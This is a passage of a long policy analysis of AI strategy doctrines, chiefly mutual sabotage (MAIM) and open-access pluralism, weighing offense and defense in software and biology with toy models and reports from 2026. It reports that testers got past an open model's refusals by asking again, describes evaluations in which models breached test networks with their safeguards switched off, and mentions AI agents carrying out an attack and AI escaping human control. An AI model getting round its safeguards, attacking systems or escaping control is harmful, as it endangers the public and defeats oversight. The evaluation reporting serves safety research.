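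This part of the strategy depends on the paper's view of the offense-defense balance. Open-source pluralists hope that if everyone has strong AI, the many defenders will outdo the few attackers. Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt this for the worst weapons, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and deliver a cure, and operators of power grids and water systems often run old software that they can't easily take offline to patch.

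These are good reasons to think that misuse favors attackers, at least for now. They don't show that a state with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which is a question about the balance of power between states. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the paper treats AI as favoring offense in general without explaining how new weapons would upset that balance. Delaney gives reasons to doubt that they would. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

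The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. The paper recommends that the United States make more of its own AI chips, because it depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and bring AI and drones into its armed forces. Keeping up with rivals can make a standoff calmer, even though these measures sound like racing. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

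The paper compares this package with three other strategies. It rejects leaving AI development and release almost entirely unrestricted because that would arm terrorists. It rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which each country promises to stop at some danger point, because nobody could enforce it. It criticizes seeking a monopoly through something like a Manhattan Project because that strategy assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction without trying to prevent it. This last criticism applies to Aschenbrenner's project and to the more ambitious versions of the entente. But the unrestricted strategy doesn't describe Buterin's program well, since his program would slow AI down if defenses weren't ready.

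### Prevention and retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But while a state under MAD retaliates after an enemy attacks, a state under MAIM acts before its rival has harmed anyone, to stop the rival from gaining the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. They don't expect MAIM to keep the peace permanently, but want it to hold for some years until states can move to a more stable system that they can verify.

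Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it makes striking first the official policy. MAIM also applies to the situation that worried Jervis, in which a state expects to lose by waiting.

A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why ordinary deterrence has trouble with an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the fixed cost of attacking. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

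V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If π is one half, I is 10 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed 120. If D is 200, the prize has to exceed 220, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the model's AGI race, however, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because a state's rival can cause one anyway. The state faces the same damage whether it races or waits, so even the prospect of extinction doesn't discourage it from racing.

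MAIM is an attempt to change this. A state that can stop its rival's project can reduce the danger without building a superintelligence itself.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence using seven conditions that made MAD work, including a clear red line, good warning of an attack, knowledge of who launched it, and a high chance that retaliation succeeds. They find that MAIM clearly lacks several of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges prevention by the standards of retaliation. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would know who had carried it out.

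The reply is right about those two conditions, but prevention makes other conditions more important. A government that retaliates already knows an attack has happened, while one trying to prevent an attack has to judge what a rival's project will become. If its sabotage fails, it may not get another chance.

### What a racer has to lose

Deterrence works when breaking the rule is worse than obeying it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary published by the research organization RAND a few days after the MAIM paper, argues that MAIM may fail this test. A state loses its program whether it gives in or is sabotaged for refusing, so it might as well defy the threat.

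A made-up example shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that rivals detect a project and disable it in time, V the value of the prize, C the added cost of being sabotaged, and S the value of holding back. A state races if

(1 − q)V − qC > S

If V is 100, C is 20 and S is 10, deterrence requires q to be above 0.75, which means rivals must be able to catch and stop more than three in four attempts. If sabotage does no harm beyond ending the program, so that C is 0, q has to be above 0.9. If holding back is also worth nothing, so that S is 0, no q below 1 is enough, because any chance of success is worth more than holding back.

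Under the same formula, rivals could make deterrence easier in two ways. Starting from the first set of numbers, they could raise C from 20 to 80 by threatening to hit much more than the AI project. A q of 0.5 would then be enough. They could get the same result by raising S from 10 to 40, which means making a state better off if it holds back. In this example, 30 units of reward lower the required q as much as 60 units of extra punishment, without anyone having to threaten a wider war.

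Raising S is hard because a state that holds back has to trust that its rival is holding back too and will not crush it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. It concludes that this would be very difficult if adversaries were confident that America would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but that a promise could help considerably if they were unsure. Delaney suggests giving American AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments or build AI that lacks the same rule, but he doubts that Washington would want to bind itself so tightly.

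Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman and colleagues by arguing that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If rivals tied their worst threats to recursion, the state might choose slower and safer methods. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would persist if it expected its rivals to respond this way.

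These are real benefits, but slowing a racer down is much less than deterring it, and sabotage may only ever cause delay. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but expressing only his own views, David Abecassis notes that developers who notice a damaged training run can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly and carried on at a slower pace, though he admits that this is a small sample.

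Suppose rivals have a 75% chance of stopping any one attempt, but the racing state can rebuild and try three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 58%, so a deterrent that looked strong enough for one attempt is more likely than not to fail over three.

### Recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and his coauthors give intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AI entirely by themselves, as the clearest example of something worth deterring. They would consider disruption justified if a rival state had thousands of AIs doing this, but they would allow AI that only assists human researchers.

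Abecassis objects that this red line comes too late. If a recursion could produce a decisive weapon within days or weeks, rivals might not notice in time, let alone agree on a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, and that inspections could help states enforce an earlier line if it took less time.

A longer interval would help only if rivals could tell when it had begun. The share of research that AI does can rise gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Amodei attributes AI's recent acceleration mainly to AI helping to build its next generation, though he doesn't seem to think companies have reached full recursive self-improvement. A foreign government would find it very hard to tell how far along they were.

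Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a deterrent doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is still more careful than if it knew nobody would shoot.

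Vague threats work less well for AI research. Attacking a power grid is a distinct act, and a country gives up little by not doing it. Using a little more AI in research is a small, profitable step that looks much like the last one, and a company that doesn't take it may lose to a competitor. A vague threat could make governments cautious about the final step but do little to prevent the many steps before it.

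Inspections also pose a circular problem. Hendrycks and his coauthors say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis points out that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and may need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying, rough warnings and small escalations, and improve from there. This might work if the early warnings are mostly right.

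Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to act. But this would mean stopping advanced AI well before it became dangerous, and MAIM was attractive because countries could keep most of AI's benefits.

### False alarms

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that governments could miss a real threat or attack an imaginary one. They can count chips and photograph data centers, but this may not reveal a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Research is also spread across many labs,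 often with several sites each, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret the evidence.

The access an intelligence agency needs to spy on a rival's AI progress can also let it steal the rival's methods, so the rival has reason to treat any intrusion as an attempt to catch up. Governments would also have an incentive to understate their AI capabilities to avoid sabotage, and a rival that discovered the deception would trust them even less.

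False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. For example, a state might watch 100 large AI projects, one of which is a secret bid for dominance. If its analysts recognize a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of harmless projects, they will flag about five harmless projects on average, and about five out of six alarms will be false. An attack on every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the mistakes, but a state that fears a sudden breakthrough may not feel able to wait.

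Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that without escalation ladders, transparency and regular communication, frightened states would attack in a less orderly way. This is a good defense if states would turn to sabotage anyway. Otherwise, persuading them that a rival's data center may threaten their survival creates a new danger. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in these terms. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which wide use of AI mattered as much as having the best model.

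### Would states carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would act even if they saw the danger. Training an AI model is normal and legal, while firing missiles at a data center is an act of war. To order a strike, a leader would have to be very confident in a theory about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The country attacked could also retaliate. The United States announced in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the possibility of American domination to the possibility of a nuclear attack.

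Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but governments later organized their defense around it.

But the power grid example also weakens the case for MAIM. If the possibility of nuclear retaliation has helped keep rivals from attacking the American grid, it should also make them hesitate to attack American data centers, which the United States may consider just as important. For MAIM to work, the threat of sabotage must be more frightening than the threat of retaliation for it. Covert operations that cause limited damage might meet this condition, but they are also the most likely to cause only delay.

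Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A racing state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects much easier to disrupt, since security at most labs is lax and a state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

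After reading this exchange, Delaney estimated the odds of the prediction, taking China as the state that might sabotage an American project. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

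His estimates also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the race would continue under sabotage, and in others there could be war between nuclear powers. The estimates are rough, and changing any of them by ten points would noticeably change the results. But even without counting the cases where China never acts, a strategy that succeeds 25% of the time and produces an unresolved confrontation 17% of the time needs to be much better than its alternatives.

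### The case for resilience

By 2026, two of the RAND critics had moved from criticizing MAIM to designing alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. In April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed a similar approach, which also borrows from the Cold War and relies on resilience without disrupting American technological progress.

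This advice is nearly the opposite of MAIM's. Mazarr wants data centers hidden, dispersed, defended and backed up so that nobody can gain from attacking them, while Hendrycks and his coauthors want them visible and exposed so that nobody can use them to take over. A government can't fully follow both, and which one it should choose depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power.

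Mazarr expects advanced AI to emerge through many small steps and to help more in some fields than in others. Even brilliant discoveries would take years to test and manufacture, so no single moment would give one side complete dominance or the other a good reason to attack. He expects the main danger to be a growing series of separate incidents, such as terrorist misuse or AI systems that cause harm on their own, and he thought the first might come within months.

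The events of 2026 give each side some support. The attack by OpenAI's agents that summer was much like the incidents Mazarr had in mind. If Amodei is right about why AI has sped up, the process that could produce a sudden lead is also partly under way. Resilience is the better preparation for a gradual transition because it protects people without requiring anyone to judge a rival's intentions. But if a recursion produced a sudden leap, or if the AI escaped human control, outsiders would find it much harder to shut down hardened and scattered data centers.

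### Equality at the top

MAIM would leave a pluralistic order among the great powers. It is the only one of the four doctrines in which the strongest actors' security depends on their being vulnerable themselves.

The order would be centralized below the great powers, with governments deciding who could use the most dangerous models. Most countries can't sabotage a superpower's project, so they would have no place in the standoff and would have to hope that the superpowers kept one another in check.

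The doctrine would also push governments to control their own AI companies. American labs make many of the decisions about American AI, and if one of them began a recursion, China might hold the US government responsible. A government that could be attacked for what a private company does would want the power to stop that company quickly. It might end up with much of the authority that Aschenbrenner wants it to have, though its purpose would be to slow AI development.

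MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough that terrorists and criminals can't steal the model weights, but vulnerable enough that a rival state can disrupt them. This is possible in principle, since a state has far more resources than those groups and doesn't need a copy of a model to damage the building it runs in. But the range of security levels that meets both conditions is narrow, and it would disappear if AI made defenses strong enough to stop states or attacks easy enough for anyone to carry out.

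Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would also preserve the current balance of power, which could let today's authoritarian governments last. Amodei wants democracies to use their lead to change that. Under MAIM, the attempt could count as a bid for dominance. The standoff also would not stop either government from using its AI against its own people.

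## Can defenses hold if many people have powerful AI?

The entente, a government project and MAIM would all keep the most dangerous AI away from ordinary people. Restricting access makes sense only if a few of those people could use the AI to do harm that everyone else, using the same AI, couldn't prevent. Open-source pluralists expect the defenders to cope. Their position depends on the misuse balance. By the end of 2026, there was a good deal of evidence about that balance for software and much less for biology.

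### A simple model of misuse

The numbers in this model are invented, and they only show what the argument depends on. Suppose a million people or groups have AI strong enough to help with a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting one in any given year. That makes 10 attempts a year on average. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about

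1 − exp(−10s)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Risk in one year | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 3% |

Suppose the alternative is a central authority that prevents every such attack but has a 1% chance each year of failing catastrophically, for example by turning on the people it protects. The two arrangements are equally risky when s is about 0.001, so pluralism is safer only if defenses stop more than 999 of every 1,000 attempts. More generally, if the authority's yearly risk is c and the number of attempts per year is a, the break-even value of s is roughly c/a. If attempts increased tenfold, defenses would have to fail a tenth as often to break even.

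The estimate of ten attempts a year may be far too high. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which implies only about one such person in a group of a million. But a popular open model could have many more than a million users.

Real attempts also wouldn't be independent, because a weakness that one attacker can use stays open to the others until someone fixes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that defenses are bad, with s at 0.01, and a 90% chance that they are perfect. The average s is still 0.001, but the risk over 30 years falls from 26% to about 9.5%. If the defenses are bad, though, society could expect about three catastrophes in those 30 years if nobody improved them.

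The model treats all catastrophes as equally bad and doesn't account for recovery. Survivors of an attack that kills a million people can rebuild and learn from it. Humanity can't recover from extinction, and it may not be able to recover from a dictatorship that takes permanent control. Someone who thinks society could recover from most attacks but not from the authority's failure should therefore tolerate a much higher s than 0.001, though someone who expects attacks to threaten human survival should not.

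The model's largest omission is that AI changes both attack and defense. Suppose a new AI system makes attacks four times as likely to succeed against existing defenses, but also lets defenders block three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. Then s returns to its original value. But if defenders need two years to deploy these improvements, attacks are four times as likely to succeed until then. A central authority wouldn't prevent every attack either, because people could still use stolen or older models.

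### Glasswing's head start for defenders

Anthropic tried to shorten the dangerous period for software by letting defenders use Claude Mythos Preview first. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

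Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were very old. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

The most detailed public results come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for a single release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Even with a high-severity bug, an attacker usually has to get through more than one of Firefox's several layers of protection to take over someone's computer.

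The model's failed attacks are just as encouraging for defenders. Security researchers had previously found several ways around one of Firefox's protections, all of the same general type. Mozilla responded with a design change that blocked the whole type instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI's work, they saw many attempts of this type, and the new design had stopped them all. Buterin hopes formal verification will make this kind of defense common.

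Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that heavy searching for software flaws eventually favors the defender, and Firefox may be approaching that point. Mozilla doesn't think it has found all the old bugs, but it plans to have AI check new code as programmers add it. That would address one weakness of the model, which assumes that no new flaws appear.

But Firefox is an unusually favorable case. Mozilla already had a security team and automated testing systems, and more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. A project with two volunteers gains much less from early AI access.

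In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complains that owners have patched almost none of the reported flaws, and that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal and sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the totals. Mozilla's figures are better evidence because it published a sample of the bug reports. They also partly support Schneier's first point, since Mozilla had found many serious bugs with an older public model before it got access to Mythos.

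The British government tested a similar approach by using frontier models to look for weaknesses in the systems of nine public bodies, according to its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The models cost about £13,000 to run, and the organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses found. This suggests that defense can be cheap when someone is responsible for acting on the results.

Project Glasswing is a centralized way of protecting a pluralistic world. Anthropic, a private company, decided which defenders would get a head start, and the others had to wait. It added about 150 organizations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened a program that gives qualified security professionals one of three levels of access. Anthropic still decides who gets access, though less arbitrarily than before.

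### Why patching speed matters as much as discovery

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. It had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and the maintainers had patched 75.

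Part of the gap arose because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic also described a bottleneck in patching. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

Finding flaws does little for defenders unless they also fix them. In the example of a program with ten flaws, an attacker who finds five has nothing to use if the defender has found and fixed all ten. If the defender has found all ten but fixed only 14% of them, the proportion in Anthropic's May figures, the attacker has 4.3 usable flaws on average, down from five with no fixes.

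Faster discovery can also make the backlog worse. Suppose a team receives 40 reports of serious flaws a month and can fix 10. After six months, 180 flaws remain unfixed. If an AI tool doubles the reports to 80 a month and the team still fixes 10, the backlog grows to 420. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so the longer list doesn't itself make the software less safe. But an attacker with a similar model will probably find many of the same flaws, and a leak of the list would reveal all of them.

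Installing the fix is often the slowest step. Browsers can update themselves overnight, but hospitals and power companies can rarely patch their systems that quickly. Releasing a patch also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was, so people who install it late can be worse off than before it came out. But the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that faster patching could cause operational problems of its own if firms can't test changes and recover from bad ones. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre quotes this warning in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026).

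Incomplete repairs may also become more dangerous, because whatever a company fails to clean up after one break-in may make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which one AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

AI can speed up repairs too. In its first three weeks, a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, helped businesses patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work mainly because the businesses were fixing their own code. The speed of repairs in that case depended on whether people had the authority and time to make changes, which a better model doesn't provide.

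### The December test

The strongest evidence that AI favors attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests, and by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

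Unlike the earlier tests, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, followed many of the recommended defensive practices, and had the NCSC review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra still got through in all 12 runs. The typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a typical cost of $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

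The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI therefore says the results don't reflect what the public can do with these models.

The test was run without safeguards, which is a good reason not to worry too much about what ordinary OpenAI customers could do. But anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a test without them is the right one for judging pluralism. It gives a rough idea of what anybody could do if a model this strong were free to download.

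The lack of defenders in AISI's test is a more serious limitation, because a real company may notice an intruder and shut it out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, suggests that detection would matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at finding and exploiting flaws 100% of the time on average, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was hardly better at avoiding detection, at 52% compared with 51%. If that pattern continues, defenders who watch their networks closely will keep an advantage that the December test leaves out.

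Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result for the same model, since Irregular and AISI tested different systems and AISI's mistake gave the model some extra help. Very few real networks are fully hardened. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI says its results support that rating. OpenAI reserves it for models that can, without human help, develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

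A company with access to such a model could run the same $168 attack on its own network as a security test. Testing every week would cost less than $9,000 a year, and the company could fix whatever weaknesses it found. Large companies will probably do this, but many smaller ones will learn about their weaknesses only when an attacker exploits them.

### Cheap open models and old weaknesses

Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get similar models. AISI's summer paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The 4-month figure came from tests of separate skills, and the 7-month figure came from long simulated attacks, where AISI had fewer tests and less confidence in the comparison. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

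Open models were also much cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Safeguards barely slowed the testers, who got past the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again.

If the gap stayed the same, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the earlier gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jumps that closed models made in April. In July, a joint test with its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models. But Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open models are already extremely useful for organizing attacks, even if they are worse at discovering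 new flaws.

On November 24, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally bought access to closed models. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

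This is good evidence for pluralism in one respect. Open models had spread widely and criminals were using them, but the defenses that worked were ordinary ones that don't require controlling who has AI. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding about detection.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The NCSC is least likely to have seen the stealthier attacks, and it warns that future tools may do more to avoid detection. The open models in use were behind the frontier, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when the abilities shown in the December test become freely available. Finally, most organizations have known about good practice for years and haven't followed it. Their weaknesses were tolerable because a human attacker would probably never get around to exploiting them, but an AI that can search everyone at once removes that protection.

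In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), NCSC technology official David Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. If an attacker's AI agent breaks something, the victim suffers the damage, but a company that lets an agent rearrange its network to stop an intruder may take its own services offline.

Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates by the fall, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. Yet as late as November 3, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The defenders' head start may have worked, or attackers may not have needed the newly discovered flaws while so many old weaknesses were still open. The NCSC's later report supports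 the second explanation, so attackers may not have seriously tested the first wave of patches yet.

None of these attacks was a catastrophe in the misuse model's sense. Thousands of break-ins a year can be expensive and frightening without threatening a country's survival. In software, attackers currently seem to have the advantage when a system is neglected, and defenders when it is well maintained. The defenders' position could improve as AI does more of the patching, provided the organizations that run old systems change faster than they usually do.

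### What AI adds to a biological attack

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports the best experiment so far on AI and biological misuse. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

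This is more informative than a written exam, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work very well and still not help someone who is making mistakes at the bench. The need for physical work may also be why AI has changed hacking faster than biology. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but in a laboratory it can only advise the person doing the work.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. If it had two equal groups and 10% of unaided novices would finish the tasks, it would usually detect a rise to about 28% but would miss a rise to 20% more than half the time. That smaller rise would still double the number of capable people, which would matter for public safety. The trial also did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from expert advice.

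The models have improved a lot since then. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with existing chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

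These judgments and the trial measure different things. A company should apply a threshold as a precaution before it knows whether a model would help a real attacker, because it can't run the experiment that would settle the question. But the trial showed no large effect in mid-2025, several generations of models ago, so it can no longer support the claim that current AI gives novices no help. Someone needs to repeat it with newer models and people who have some training.

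### The slower clock of biological defense

Amodei's remark that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders is partly about time. No biological defense works like a fix for a browser flaw, which engineers can copy to any number of computers for almost nothing and withdraw the next day if it causes problems.

Vaccines are the closest equivalent to a software patch. Scientists designed one of the first Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first approvals in Western countries came in December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. Most of the world waited longer for doses. AI can help with design, but that step was already fast. It may also shorten trials and improve factories somewhat, but volunteers' bodies will still take weeks to respond to each dose.

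Even a vaccine developed in 100 days, which would be extremely fast, could arrive too late to prevent most of the damage from an epidemic. If 100 people have a virus and the number doubles every five days, about 105 million people will have caught it after 100 days. Other measures can give a vaccine time to work by slowing the spread. If they stretched the doubling time to 20 days, only about 3,200 people would have caught the virus by then.

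Earlier detection gives defenders more time. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak ten days sooner means facing a quarter as many cases. But this helps only if people act on the warning, and somebody has to monitor constantly for a threat that may not appear for decades. Governments tend to cut such programs in quiet years.

Air filters work even against unknown pathogens, much as Mozilla's design change blocked a whole type of attack in advance. But Mozilla could make its change once for all Firefox users, while the owners of schools and offices have to refit each building separately, long before an attack.

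Searching for weaknesses also works less well as a defense in biology. Mozilla can fix a flaw it finds in Firefox, but a researcher who finds a new way for a disease to harm people can't remove that vulnerability from anyone's body, and the discovery itself may be dangerous. Defenders therefore can't use strong AI to find and fix every weakness, as they eventually do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They have to rely more on protections that work against many pathogens.

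Biological attackers also face obstacles. They need materials, equipment, practical skill and months of work that other people might notice, while a hacker can try thousands of targets overnight. This should keep biological attempts rare, but rare attacks can still create more risk than frequent ones if each is much more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the misuse model, 10,000 serious cyberattacks a year that each have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe create a yearly risk of 0.1%. One biological attack every two years with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe creates a yearly risk of 1%, ten times as much. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a long record of harmless failures in biology, like the one Alexander cites, isn't enough to show that the risk is low.

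### Different rules for software and pathogens

The balance between attack and defense varies by domain, so a doctrine can be right for software but wrong for pathogens. Restricting strong AI to very few users would deprive most defenders of the best tool for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. Giving defenders a head start before widening access looks better, as long as users have enough time to install the patches. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser but is probably too short for a water company.

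The case for restricting access is much stronger for pathogens. Wide access helps defenders less, because their main problems are setting up factories, running clinical trials and upgrading buildings. Delaying an AI model's release by six months, for example, would barely change how many buildings have good air filters. But wide access could help attackers a lot if AI ever made up for missing laboratory skills.

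A general-purpose model that is excellent at programming may also be excellent at advising on biology, so a developer who publishes its weights may be releasing both abilities. One possible solution is to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. In October, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that the protection might not survive further training. General models that can reason their way to missing knowledge may be even harder to limit this way.

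Controls can also be applied outside the model, at a choke point like the synthetic DNA suppliers in Bostrom's example. If checks on the suppliers' customers worked well enough, pluralists could keep open models for most purposes. The case for broader controls, such as a government AGI project or a coalition that decides who gets chips, is strongest if such checks fail, or if models become able to help people evade them before buildings and vaccine factories are ready.

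## Can a lead in AI be kept and turned into lasting dominance?

Controls that keep powerful AI from a criminal gang may do little to keep it from China. The entente, a government project and MAIM all depend, in different ways, on the project-security and interstate balances. Much new evidence about both balances emerged in 2026.

### The size of the lead

Most estimates put Chinese models between three months and a year behind American ones. DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the frontier when it released its V4 model in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap at 3 to 12 months in a report translated by 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind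 closed models in cybersecurity. These estimates all fit Amodei's figure of rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

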